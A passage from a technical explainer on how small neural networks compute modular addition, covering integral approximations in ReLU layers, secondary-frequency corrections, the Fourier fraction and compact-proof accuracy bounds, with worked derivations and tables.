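2. A positive multiplier passes straight through a ReLU, because ReLU(ux) = u ReLU(x) when u is positive. So r and the size of cos(w_k(a−b)/2) can move outside it.
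3. Write s for w_k(a+b)/2 and t for w_k c. Multiplying by the output weight and adding up all neurons with frequency k gives
   |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| × Σ r r′ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ).
4. If the phases are spread around the whole circle, this sum approximates an integral over φ, in the way that narrow rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The product r r′ gives its width, and ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) gives its height.

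The integral is

F = ∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ, with φ running from −π to π.

It takes five steps to evaluate:

1. Substitute θ = s + φ. The range is still a full circle, and cos(t + 2φ) becomes cos(2θ − d), where d = 2s − t.
2. Drop the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, since the ReLU is zero there. This leaves θ between −π/2 and π/2.
3. Expand cos(2θ − d) into cos 2θ cos d + sin 2θ sin d. The product cos θ sin 2θ takes opposite values at θ and −θ, so its integral is zero. What remains is F = cos d × ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ.
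4. Replace cos θ cos 2θ with (cos θ + cos 3θ)/2.
5. Integrate from −π/2 to π/2. The integral of cos θ is 2 and the integral of cos 3θ is −2/3, so the total is (2 − 2/3)/2 = 2/3.

Therefore F = (2/3) cos(2s − t), which is (2/3) cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

Step 2 of the first list assumed a positive multiplier, but cos(w_k(a−b)/2) is negative for some pairs. The neuron's input then changes sign, which has the same effect as moving every φ by half a turn. That moves 2φ by a full turn, so the integral stays the same. Apart from a constant, the neurons with frequency k therefore contribute

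|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

which is the pizza formula. (The trained network's scores depart from it somewhat, mainly because of smaller waves at twice each neuron's main frequency.)

Doubling the phase is essential for addition. If the output phase were φ instead of 2φ, the same calculation would give a multiple of cos(w_k(a−b)/2) cos(w_k(a+b)/2 − w_k c), which equals half of [cos(w_k(a−c)) + cos(w_k(b−c))]. The network would then favour answers close to a and b rather than their sum.

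The derivation also identifies the part of the ReLU that does the work. ReLU(x) is x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 half turns into a wave in φ that completes one cycle around the circle, and its product with the doubled wave integrates to zero. Only the absolute value contributes. (An appendix by Yip and colleagues prints the integrals for the two halves the wrong way round.)

### A sum with eight neurons

Take eight neurons with equal amplitudes and phases 45 degrees apart. Suppose s is 30 degrees, so the angle of the sum is 60 degrees, and t is also 60 degrees, so c is the right answer. Four of the neurons have a negative input and output zero. The other four are as follows.

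| Phase φ | ReLU(cos(30° + φ)) | Output weight cos(60° + 2φ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.8660 | 0.5000 | 0.4330 |
| 45° | 0.2588 | −0.8660 | −0.2241 |
| 270° | 0.5000 | −0.5000 | −0.2500 |
| 315° | 0.9659 | 0.8660 | 0.8365 |

The products add up to 0.7954. Each rectangle is one eighth of a circle wide, or π/4, so the estimate of the integral is 0.625. The exact value is 2/3, so the eight-neuron estimate is about 6% too low.

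For an answer on the opposite side of the circle, every output weight changes sign and the estimate is −0.625. For an answer a quarter turn away, it is 0.029 when it should be 0. Because of these errors, the score peaks at 62.6 degrees instead of 60. Neighbouring answers modulo 59 are 6.1 degrees apart on the circle, so a 2.6-degree error would not give a wrong answer the highest score.

If cos(w_k(a−b)/2) were negative, the four silent neurons would be active instead of the four in the table. The total would be the same, because each silent neuron is half a turn from one in the table and has the same output weight.

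### How well trained networks fit the account

In their main network, Yip and colleagues compared the sum over neurons with the integral for every input. The error was 5% of the integral's average size at frequencies 12 and 21, and 3% at frequencies 18 and 22. This calculation assumes that each neuron's output phase is exactly twice its input phase, so it measures only the effect of uneven phases and amplitudes.

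Those errors are too large to come from a shortage of neurons. With 128 neurons, a quarter of the layer, the error would be below 0.1% if their phases were evenly spaced. But the phases are far from evenly spaced. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. If the phases were random, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average, so by this measure they are only slightly more regular than random phases.

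With equal amplitudes and random phases, a sum over about 116 neurons would typically differ from the integral by around 30%, much more than the network's sum does. Either the crowded and empty stretches of the circle alternate closely enough for their errors to cancel, or neurons in the empty stretches have larger amplitudes. Yip and colleagues note that neighbouring errors partly cancel, but say they don't know how to calculate the effect efficiently. The integral explains what the layer computes and why the phases double, but doesn't fully explain why the sum is so accurate.

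Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on their 151 networks. Among the 100 in which every neuron's input and output frequencies match, as the account requires:

- in 78, the phase relation had an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency;
- in 54, the average gap between phases was larger than the standard deviation of the gaps.

Randomly scattered phases would pass the gap test slightly more than half the time at any one frequency, so the figure of 54 is little evidence of whether training spaces the phases evenly. The accuracy of the sum is more informative. Across the 100 networks, all the measured errors were below 0.1 at 295 of the 358 key frequencies (82%), compared with an average size of 0.85 for the absolute-value integral.

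Yip and colleagues conclude that numerical integration appears in most trained networks. That is reasonable for the 100 networks on which they ran the error calculation, but they did not run it on the other 51. They confirmed phase doubling at every key frequency in 78 of the 151 networks, just over half. In the rest, it may hold at only some frequencies.

### Fully connected networks

Before the integral was proposed, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gave a closed-form solution for the whole layer in a simpler network, which has no attention and whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Yip and colleagues accept that this formula describes the layer compactly but question whether trained networks follow it. They argue that Gromov showed only that the trained weights are roughly single waves, and that a different algorithm could use such weights too.

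*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* provides more of the missing evidence by studying a fully connected network with 512 ReLU neurons and no biases. The network adds modulo 23 and was trained on all 529 input pairs. Each neuron's input and output weights are close to single cosines, and its output phase is twice its input phase. The neurons cover all 11 frequencies, with phases spread around the circle and similar amplitudes.

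To see how such neurons combine, the study replaces the ReLU with squaring. A neuron with frequency k then contributes to the score of c a multiple of

cos²(w_k(a−b)/2) × [cos(w_k(a+b−c)) + 2cos(w_k c + 2φ) + cos(w_k(a+b+c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the brackets favours the right answer. It doesn't contain φ, so it is the same for every neuron with this frequency and adds up across them. The other two terms have different phases for different neurons. They cancel completely if the angles 2φ and the angles 4φ are each balanced around the circle.

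What remains is cos²(w_k(a−b)/2) × cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which one can rewrite as

½ cos(w_k(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w_k(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w_k(2b−c)).

The sum of cos(w_k z) over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies is (p − 1)/2 when z is a multiple of p and −1/2 otherwise. Each cosine term therefore sums to a single spike, at c = a + b, c = 2a or c = 2b. The spikes at 2a and 2b are errors, and they are half as high as the correct spike at a + b.

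A walk-through of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gives the example of 3 + 7 modulo 23. On a common scale, the right answer, 10, scores 10.5. The answers 6 and 14, which are twice 3 and twice 7, score 4.75, and every other answer scores −1. Increasing the network's weights can make the gap between the right answer and the others as large as necessary.

This result assumes that every neuron is a single wave with an exactly doubled phase, that every frequency has the same number of neurons, that the phases balance, and that the product of the squared input amplitude and the output amplitude is the same for all neurons. (The study mistakenly squares the output amplitude instead.) The trained network comes close to meeting all of these assumptions. Its fitted cosines nearly coincide with the weights, and the averages of the sines and cosines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ are close to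 zero. But the study reports no count across many networks comparable to the 78 of 151.

Squaring is the least realistic assumption. The trained network uses ReLU, and the study found that training with squaring is often unstable because a few neurons come to dominate. To justify the substitution, the study tested a network trained with ReLU after replacing ReLU with other functions, without further training. The network still got every pair right with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸ or eˣ. With x or x³, it got about 4% right, which is no better than guessing among 23 answers. This fits the derivation of the integral, in which only the function's even part, the part that is the same for x and −x, contributes.

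Given the swap, squaring is a reasonable substitute for ReLU when studying accuracy, but the two give different scores. A ReLU layer multiplies each frequency by |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| rather than its square. With that factor, the last step of the derivation gives false spikes at 2a and 2b that are about one third as high as the correct spike, instead of half. The ReLU network should therefore separate the right answer from 2a and 2b more clearly than the proved formula does.

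The study also tested the assumptions on idealised networks with 128 neurons.

| Frequencies used | Loss | Range of phases | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0 to 0.4π | 4.82 |
| 2 | 0.602 | 0 to 0.8π | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.0288 | 0 to 1.2π | 1.19 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 | 2.99 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 1.6π | 3.54 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 11 (all) | 7.41 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 to 2π | 7.41 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The loss is lower for phases up to 1.2π than for phases up to 1.6π, so a wider range isn't always better, although the study cites these results as evidence that a full range is the most efficient. The balance conditions explain the difference, because phases spread evenly from 0 to π already balance both 2φ and 4φ: 2φ covers one full circle and 4φ covers two. A range of 1.2π is only 0.2π from π, while 1.6π is at least 0.4π from both π and 2π.

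Phase doubling can also be explained by how the network trains. While all the weights are still small, the gradient pushes a neuron's output weights towards a cosine with phase 2φ, where φ is the input phase. The output phase turns towards 2φ and the input phase turns the other way, until the output phase is twice the input phase. The amplitudes grow fastest after that. The study derives this for a squaring activation and small initial weights. For ReLU, it shows that a neuron whose phase is already doubled keeps it doubled in the limit of large p.

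The cancellation within each frequency can also occur in the transformers if they have enough neurons with balanced phases. The spikes, however, need all the frequencies, and the transformer trained on addition mod 113 uses only five of 56. Its scores therefore can't form a near-perfect lookup table, and the right answer's score exceeds the others by the smaller margin that five cosines provide.

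### Networks with learned attention

Neither derivation covers the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. Both begin with a neuron that receives equal shares of a and b, but in that network the shares depend on the inputs. The attention formula from 2023 shows what this changes. If χ is the phase of the wave in a head with frequency k, a neuron with the same frequency receives the plain average of its waves plus an extra term proportional to

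sin²(w_k(a−b)/2) × [cos(φ − χ) − cos(w_k(a+b) + φ + χ)].

The last cosine is a wave in a + b at the full angle, so the neurons don't need to double the angle. It is strongest when w_k(a−b)/2 is a quarter turn, where the plain average vanishes and the pizza formula fails. This could be how learned attention makes a network's accuracy independent of a − b.

But the extra wave has phase φ + χ, not 2φ. The neurons that read one head share the same χ but have many different values of φ, so output weights that work for the plain average don't work for the extra wave. A network that relies substantially on the products probably needs a different arrangement of phases. The disc-shaped neuron inputs found by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that the extra term is small. If it is, the integral may still describe most of what the layer does.

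Settling this for the mod-113 network would require measuring the input and output phases of its neurons at each frequency. The results for frequencies 35 and 52, where attention seems to do the multiplying, might differ from those for 14, 41 and 42. The next steps would be to redo the integral with the extra term and check whether the 79 neurons that the polynomials fit poorly follow the same pattern.

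## What the unexplained remainder consists of

The clock formula leaves four things unaccounted for in the 113-number network that Nanda and colleagues analysed:

- about 5% of the variance of the scores;
- the 79 neurons whose single-frequency polynomials fall short of the 85% threshold;
- the bypass around the MLP layer;
- a sixth frequency in the embedding, which later layers hardly use.

Each of these could be noise, leftover memorisation or structure. Noise has no regular relation to the sum. Leftover memorisation helps on the training pairs and does nothing useful on the others. Structure is a regular part of the computation that the formula omits. The clock algorithm would still be a correct account of how the network adds if the remainder were noise or memorisation, but it would be incomplete if the remainder included structure.

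### What each part could be

Weight decay makes it less likely that the remainder is pure noise. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each step multiplies every weight by 0.999 before applying the gradient update. The network had lost most of its memorised answers by step 14,000. Over the remaining 26,000 steps, a weight with no support from the gradient would have shrunk by a factor of about 200 billion, so something in training kept the remainder in place. The remainder need not have been very useful, because the optimiser rescales gradients and even a tiny one can sustain a weight. Some of it could also be a by-product of useful parts, like the unwanted waves that every ReLU neuron produces.

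The bypass most plausibly carries structure rather than memorised training answers, because removing it makes the network less confident on unseen pairs, and removing memorised answers would not. It passes the output of the attention heads straight to the scores, including any products that the heads form at frequencies 35 and 52, so it may carry a little of the clock algorithm. It may also carry corrections that depend on a alone or b alone. In the constant-attention networks that Yip and colleagues trained, the bypass mostly accounted for less than 3% of the variance of the scores.

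The sixth embedding frequency and the 79 neurons are harder to classify. The replacements by Palumbo and colleagues showed that the answers on held-out pairs don't depend on the sixth frequency, or on anything in the 79 neurons except waves in a + b. Those neurons could still help with addition, store training answers or do some of both. It would be easy to check whether they store answers, because a neuron that does should behave differently on training pairs than on unseen pairs with the same sum.

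### The case for leftover memorisation

The best-known evidence is that removing the unexplained part of the scores lowers the test loss, whether that part is filtered out or the scores are replaced with the five-cosine formula. Removing memorised answers would have this effect, since they carry no information about unseen pairs and can only disturb the scores for those pairs.

The order of events during training supports the same conclusion. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies in the scores, the filtered network became accurate on unseen pairs before the full network did. They conclude that the network "figures out how to generalize modulo deleting noise before it removes the noise". The filtered accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the filter averages over pairs and so makes even a lookup table accurate. The early fall in the restricted loss is better evidence.

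*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* reports a similar result for ten transformers with nearly the same layout, trained on 20% of the pairs modulo 113 with a different optimiser. Scores filtered to keep only the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training pairs reached 50% accuracy on unseen pairs roughly 700 updates before the full scores did. The paper attributes this to the filter removing memorised terms. It describes the frequencies as frequencies of the answer c. If the filter acts on c alone, it treats each pair separately, so the early accuracy can't come from averaging over pairs.

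There is also a hint in the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs. These generalised straight away, so they probably memorised less.

| Share of pairs used for training | Unexplained variance of the scores |
|---|---|
| 30% (main network) | 5% |
| 40% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 8.8% |
| 60% | 3.6% |
| 70% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 36.1% |
| 90% | 1.4% |

Apart from the 80% network, which probably uses frequencies missing from its list, the networks that grokked have larger remainders than those that didn't. But this pattern could easily be chance, because each row is a single network, and five networks that grokked addition modulo 109 have remainders of only 1.5% to 4.8%.

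None of this directly tests whether the remainder holds memorised answers. If it does, removing it should raise the loss on the roughly 3,830 training pairs and lower it on the other 8,940. Nanda and colleagues report how much the test loss falls but give no matching figure for the training pairs. A second test would keep only the remainder and check whether it favours the right answer more on training pairs than on unseen ones. The paper's excluded loss covers only the training pairs.

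The test loss may have fallen for another reason. If the right answer's lead varied regularly with a − b, as it does in the pizza algorithm, filtering would even out the leads. The loss could then fall, because the average depends mostly on the pairs with the smallest leads. In that case, filtering would have removed this regular variation rather than noise or memorisation.

### A remainder that turned out to be structure

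Yip and colleagues found something similar in their main network, which adds modulo 59. When they regressed its scores on both formulas, the pizza formula fit worse, even though the network's attention is constant and its ReLU layer approximates the integral that leads to that formula. They then separated the contributions of the ReLU's two halves, x/2 and |x|/2, and repeated the regressions on the |x|/2 contribution alone.

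| R² | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Part from \|x\|/2 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The absolute value produces the pizza formula almost exactly, but something in the linear part, x/2, makes the total look like a clock. The linear part integrates to zero for the main waves, so the cause has to be a smaller component of the neurons' inputs.

Yip and colleagues traced the remainder to the secondary frequency, the second-strongest in a neuron's input, which is usually twice the main one. Neurons with main frequency 12 have 24 as their secondary frequency. Those with main frequency 22 have 15, because twice 22 is 44, and frequencies 44 and 59 − 44 = 15 give the same cosine. If the main wave has phase φ, the secondary wave has a phase of about 2φ + π.

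### How the secondary frequency changes the scores

Adding π to a wave's phase turns it upside down. A neuron with main frequency k therefore receives from a, up to a scale factor,

cos(w_k a + φ) − q cos(2w_k a + 2φ),

where q is the size of the secondary wave relative to the main one. It receives the same expression in b. The effect on the scores takes three steps to work out.

1. Attention averages the two contributions. The secondary waves average to −q cos(w_k(a−b)) cos(w_k(a+b) + 2φ). The angles contain no halves this time, because the frequency is already doubled.
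2. The linear part of the ReLU halves this, and the output matrix multiplies it by cos(w_k c + 2φ).
3. Summing over neurons with phases all around the circle approximates an integral over φ from −π to π. The secondary wave and the output weight both complete two cycles, so their product doesn't cancel:
   −(q/2) cos(w_k(a−b)) ∫ cos(w_k(a+b) + 2φ) cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = −(πq/2) cos(w_k(a−b)) cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

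The pizza term is zero when cos(w_k(a−b)/2) is zero. At that point w_k(a−b) is an odd number of half turns, so cos(w_k(a−b)) is −1 and the new term becomes +(πq/2) cos(w_k(a+b−c)). The new term supports the right answer most strongly where the pizza term gives no support. Where the pizza term is strongest, the new term has the opposite sign and slightly reduces it.

In their main text, Yip and colleagues derive this term by applying the ReLU to the secondary wave alone. A real neuron applies it to the sum of both waves, which gives a different result because the ReLU is nonlinear. They set up the integral for both waves in an appendix but don't evaluate it. The shortcut probably introduces little error, because when q is small, the secondary wave's effect on the |x|/2 part has opposite signs in neurons whose phases are half a turn apart, so it cancels to a first approximation.

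Another of their appendices supports the result with the trained weights. The linear part can't combine a with b, so its contribution to the scores is essentially one table for a plus the same table for b. A Fourier transform of that table gave waves in c − 2a at the key frequencies, with negative coefficients. This is the same term in another form, because

−cos(w_k(a−b)) cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = −½ cos(w_k(2a−c)) − ½ cos(w_k(2b−c)).

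The secondary wave lowers the scores of 2a and 2b, the wrong answers that a layer of single-wave neurons tends to favour. This also explains the extra π. A ReLU applied to a clean wave produces a weaker wave at twice the frequency, and shifting the secondary wave by π inverts it, so that it cancels most of that weaker wave.

### How small the correction is

The two regressions on the full scores allow a rough estimate of the new term's size. Suppose every frequency contributes

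[ |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| − δ cos(w_k(a−b)) ] × cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

With δ = 0.37, the clock formula has an R² of 0.985 and the pizza formula 0.86, both close to the measured values. The factor in square brackets then stays between 0.37 and 0.71 for every pair, whereas the pure pizza factor ranges from 0 to 1.

By the integrals above, δ is about 2.4 times q, so q is about 0.16. A wave of that relative size makes up about 2.5% of the variance of a neuron's input, which agrees with the earlier finding that the main frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in most neurons. Although this component is small enough to overlook in a curve fit, it determines which of the two formulas describes the scores better.

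For example, in a pure pizza, the correct answer to 17 + 17 modulo 59 had about 14 times the lead of the correct answer to 30 + 4. With δ = 0.37 at each of the three frequencies, the leads are 0.67 and 0.45, a ratio of only about 1.5. The pizza formula fitted the network behind that example better than the clock formula did, even though the network had circles at doubled frequencies, so the strength of the correction must vary between networks.

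A clock formula can therefore explain 98% of the variance of the scores in a network whose attention does no multiplication. This weakens the case that the 113-number network, where the clock formula explains 95%, relies on multiplication in its attention heads. It also suggests looking in the missing 5% for a dependence on a − b, which would appear in the scores as waves in a alone or b alone at twice the key frequencies. Modulo 113, these doubled frequencies are 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9. The filter that keeps only the key frequencies removes these waves along with any memorised answers. If the sixth embedding frequency is one of the doubled frequencies, it is probably a secondary frequency too.

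### How far the pattern extends

Across the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, the second-largest component was at twice the main frequency in about 84% of neurons (they also report 83%). Among those neurons, the phase rule held with an R² above 0.9 for most combinations of network and frequency.

In the main network, the third-largest frequency component follows a phase rule only in neurons with main frequency 12. There it is a wave at frequency 36, three times 12, with a phase of about 3φ + π. But 36 is also twice 18, another of the network's key frequencies, so the embedding already contains that wave for the neurons with main frequency 18. The fourth-largest components show no pattern. Waves without a consistent phase tend to cancel when the output matrix adds up many neurons, so this part of the remainder may be close to noise.

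Secondary waves are unlikely to explain the 79 poorly fitted neurons in the 113-number network. A strong secondary wave would spoil the fit because the nine-term polynomial has no term at twice the main frequency. But by a rough calculation, the secondary wave would have to be about half as strong as the main wave to push a neuron's fit below 85%. That is several times the strength estimated for Yip and colleagues' network. Two competing main frequencies in one neuron seem a more likely cause.

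Some common measurements would miss secondary waves. Furuta and colleagues, for example, measure how few frequencies a weight matrix uses by counting those that exceed half the size of the largest, so a wave at 16% of the main one isn't counted.

### The Fourier fraction

Most of these measures depend on a list of key frequencies, and whatever isn't on the list ends up in the remainder. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* uses a measure that needs no list, the Fourier fraction:

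1. Subtract from each neuron's activations their average over all p² pairs. Square the results and add them up over all neurons and pairs.
2. Replace each of these centred activations with the neuron's average over the p pairs that have the same sum. Square and add up again.
3. Divide the second total by the first.

The fraction is 1 if every neuron responds only to a + b, and 0 if no neuron's average response changes with the sum.

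When the fraction is low, most of what lies outside it can still be a necessary by-product of the nonlinearity. According to the study, even an ideal network with squaring neurons reaches only 2/5. Squaring cos A + cos B gives waves in 2A and 2B with amplitude ½ and waves in A + B and A − B with amplitude 1. The squared amplitudes add up to 2.5, of which the wave in A + B contributes 1. For a ReLU neuron with one clean frequency, the share is about 11%.

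The study's main experiment trained 20 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, on 80% of the pairs modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network got every training pair right and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to between 0.115 and 0.116, close to the figure for clean ReLU neurons. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%.

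The hidden features also supported accurate predictions before the networks' own output matrices produced them. At intervals, the experimenters fitted a separate output matrix to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. Matrices fitted this way reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs by update 6,500 in every run, while the networks' own took at least another 3,000 updates to reach that accuracy.

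The loss can stay flat during this much change because it measures confidence as well as correctness. In these runs it stayed near 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the right answer, whereas the 113-number network's loss was near zero. The optimiser also takes gradient steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving. The study proves that features can improve during such a plateau, but only for networks with specially constructed starting weights.

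In the ten transformers, training loss rose by a median of 33% while accuracy on unseen pairs improved, although the networks made no mistakes on the training pairs at any checkpoint. The loss rose because an adjustable multiplier on the scores shrank slowly during training. When the experimenters fixed the multiplier, the loss fell instead. At the input to the last matrix, where the by-products of the ReLU have largely cancelled, the networks' Fourier fraction rose by 0.78 to 0.83.

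Nanda and colleagues trained their main network for 26,000 steps after its test loss dropped. Tracking the Fourier fraction at the neurons and at the input to the last matrix over those steps would show whether the remainder was still shrinking when they analysed the network.

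## Worst-case error bounds computed from the weights

An incomplete explanation of a network can still support a guarantee if the unexplained part is too small to make the answer wrong, even in the worst case. For a network as small as the one that adds modulo 113, the guarantee matters less than the amount of computation needed to check it, which measures how well the prover understands the network.

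Ordinary sums work the same way. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one by one confirms that they total 500,000,500,000, which takes about a million steps and no insight. Someone who notices that the numbers form 500,000 pairs, each adding up to 1,000,001 (1 + 1,000,000, 2 + 999,999 and so on), needs only one multiplication.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a method. (All four authors of the ReLU-layer study by Yip and colleagues also worked on this paper.) The statements they prove have the form "this network's accuracy is at least b". Each proof has two parts:

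1. a computation C, which takes the network's weights and returns a number;
2. a mathematical argument Q that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are.

Running a verification program on the trained weights gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The full proof also includes an argument that the program's bound is valid for any weights. That argument is short compared with the computation, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the program. Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length and by how close the bound comes to the true accuracy.

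C can run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. It can also ignore the weights and return 0, which takes no computation and is always a valid lower bound, but a useless one. For anything between these extremes, C has to use an explanation of the network. It calculates the explained part and gives the unexplained part the worst values it could have. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation; ordinary ablation uses zero or an average instead.

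Suppose the explained part of the scores gives the right answer a lead of 15, and the unexplained part of each score lies somewhere between −3 and 3. In the worst case, the right answer loses 3 and its closest rival gains 3, which still leaves a lead of 9, so the network must be right on this input. If the range were −8 to 8, the worst-case lead would be −1, and C would have to count the input as a failure even if the network gets it right.

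A wrong explanation can pass many of the earlier tests, but here it produces a loose bound. The bound can't be false, because Q holds for any weights. Wu and colleagues therefore use compact proofs to measure completeness, since a more complete explanation should give a tighter bound or a proof that takes less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations of networks, uses the tightness of the bound to measure accuracy and the amount of computation in the proof to measure simplicity.

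A loose bound is harder to interpret than a tight one. It may mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, but it may also mean that nobody has found a computationally efficient way to bound the effect of what the explanation leaves out.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. These networks have one attention head and no MLP layer. The 151 they trained average 99.92% accuracy, and all work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and it copies what it attends to into the output scores, so the largest number dominates.

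They wrote 102 proof strategies for these networks. The table shows a few of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Subcubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

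The cubic proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't move the answer away from the largest number more than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, and the computation required grows with the cube of the number of symbols instead of the fifth power. The subcubic proofs also use the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size.

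The refinement in the fourth row deals with sums of two terms that share a variable. Minimizing each term separately takes little computation, but the two minima may require different values of the shared variable, so their total can be lower than the sum ever gets. If one term barely depends on its other variable, as in this network, one can move most of that term into the other before minimizing. This doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

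The proofs are also useful in practice for longer sequences. Running the model on every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform, but the cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

Shorter proofs used more knowledge of the network, but they generally gave weaker bounds. Gross and colleagues give two reasons: a simplification loosens the bound unless the network matches it exactly, and their understanding of the network may have gaps. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the simplification better. For one type, a measure of this fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. This supports using tightness to compare how well an explanation fits different networks, but it doesn't show how much each cause loosens a bound.

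### How small errors compound

The head's attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into a simple part and a leftover that looks like noise, and then had to bound the effect of the product of the four leftovers. The largest difference between two entries in the same row of that product matters because it could make the head give more attention to the wrong number. For one of the networks, they calculated this difference exactly and also bounded it in several ways.

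| Method | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four leftovers | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Bound them one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the four matrices' overall sizes | 2,732 |

On this scale, the attention score rises by about 7 from one number to the next. The actual leftover is too small to change which of two neighbouring numbers the head attends to more. But a proof that bounds the leftover at 97 can't rule out that the head attends more to 50 than to 63. When Gross and colleagues replaced the second method with the third, the guaranteed accuracy for this network fell from 64% to 29%.

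The bound grows because each matrix stretches some directions more than others. In the worst case, noise lies in the direction that one matrix stretches most and comes out in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Noise rarely lines up like this, but Gross and colleagues found no way to confirm that without multiplying the matrices, the compute-heavy step they wanted to avoid.

They suspect there is often no short reason why noise fails to build up. If that is right, a person could know everything important about a network and still have no short proof that it works. The length of a proof would then overstate how much of the network is still unexplained.

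### A bound for the ReLU layer

Yip and colleagues applied the method to the MLP layer of their constant-attention networks, which add modulo 59. According to their explanation, the neurons at each key frequency approximate an integral. They wanted to bound the error of that approximation for every a, b and c without running the layer on all input pairs.

They bound only the absolute-value half of the ReLU, |x|/2. The linear half, x/2, integrates to zero, so an error relative to its integral would mean nothing. Without the factor of ½, the function to integrate is

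h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| cos(t + 2φ), where s = w_k(a+b)/2 and t = w_k c.

Its integral around the circle is (4/3) cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which has an average size of 0.85. The bound takes five steps.

1. Put the neurons in order of phase and lay their rectangles end to end around the circle. The rectangle of neuron i runs from v_{i−1} to v_i and has height h(φ_i). Its width, u_i, is proportional to the product of the neuron's input and output amplitudes, and the widths add up to 2π.
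2. Limit the slope of h. Its size is at most |sin(s + φ)| |cos(t + 2φ)| + 2 |cos(s + φ)| |sin(t + 2φ)|, which never exceeds 2.
3. Limit the error of each rectangle. At a point x, the true height differs from h(φ_i) by at most 2|x − φ_i|. Over the whole rectangle, this adds up to at most
   (v_i − φ_i)² + (v_{i−1} − φ_i)² if φ_i lies inside the rectangle, and
   |(v_i − φ_i)² − (v_{i−1} − φ_i)²| if it lies outside.
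4. Add up these limits for all the neurons.
5. Add Σ u_i |ψ_i − 2φ_i| to cover neurons whose output phase ψ_i is not exactly twice the input phase. This is enough because a cosine never changes faster than its angle.

(The paper prints the two cases in step 3 the wrong way round. If the code does the same, the published bounds are off.)

None of these limits depends on a, b or c, so a single pass through the neurons covers every input and every answer. That pass requires the phases and widths, which take longer to extract from the weights. Yip and colleagues leave a faster way of checking them to future work.

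Steps 1 to 4 give a bound of 4π times the average distance between a point on the circle and the phase of the rectangle that covers it. For eight equal, evenly spaced neurons, this distance is π/16 and the bound is 2.47, which is larger than the integral's maximum. In the earlier eight-neuron example, the actual error for the right answer was only about 0.08 on this scale. The bound falls below the integral's average size only with 24 or more evenly spaced neurons.

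Yip and colleagues tighten the bound by choosing the starting point on the circle that gives the lowest total. They tighten it further by using the fact that h repeats every half turn, which lets them move all the neurons onto one half of the circle, where the rectangles are half as wide. At frequency 12, this second step lowers the total from 0.73 to 0.59. The table gives the final results for their main network as fractions of the integral's average size.

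| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All four bounds are below 1, so they are non-vacuous, meaning that they guarantee a smaller error than always predicting zero would give. At frequency 12, for example, the integral ranges from −1.33 to 1.33 and the sum over neurons is never more than 0.59 away from it. On the circle for that frequency, the absolute-value half must therefore contribute positively to every answer within about 64 degrees of the right one and negatively to every answer within about 64 degrees of the opposite point. For the answers in between, the bound does not determine the sign of the contribution. The exception is an input pair for which cos(w_k(a−b)/2) is zero, when this half contributes nothing to any answer.

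The bound also tests the phase relation. If the output phases were unrelated to the input phases, they would deviate from this relation by 90 degrees on average, and step 5 alone would add about 10 to the bound. In the trained network, step 5 adds between 0.06 and 0.14, which corresponds to an average deviation of 0.5 to 1.3 degrees.

### Why the bound is so much larger than the error

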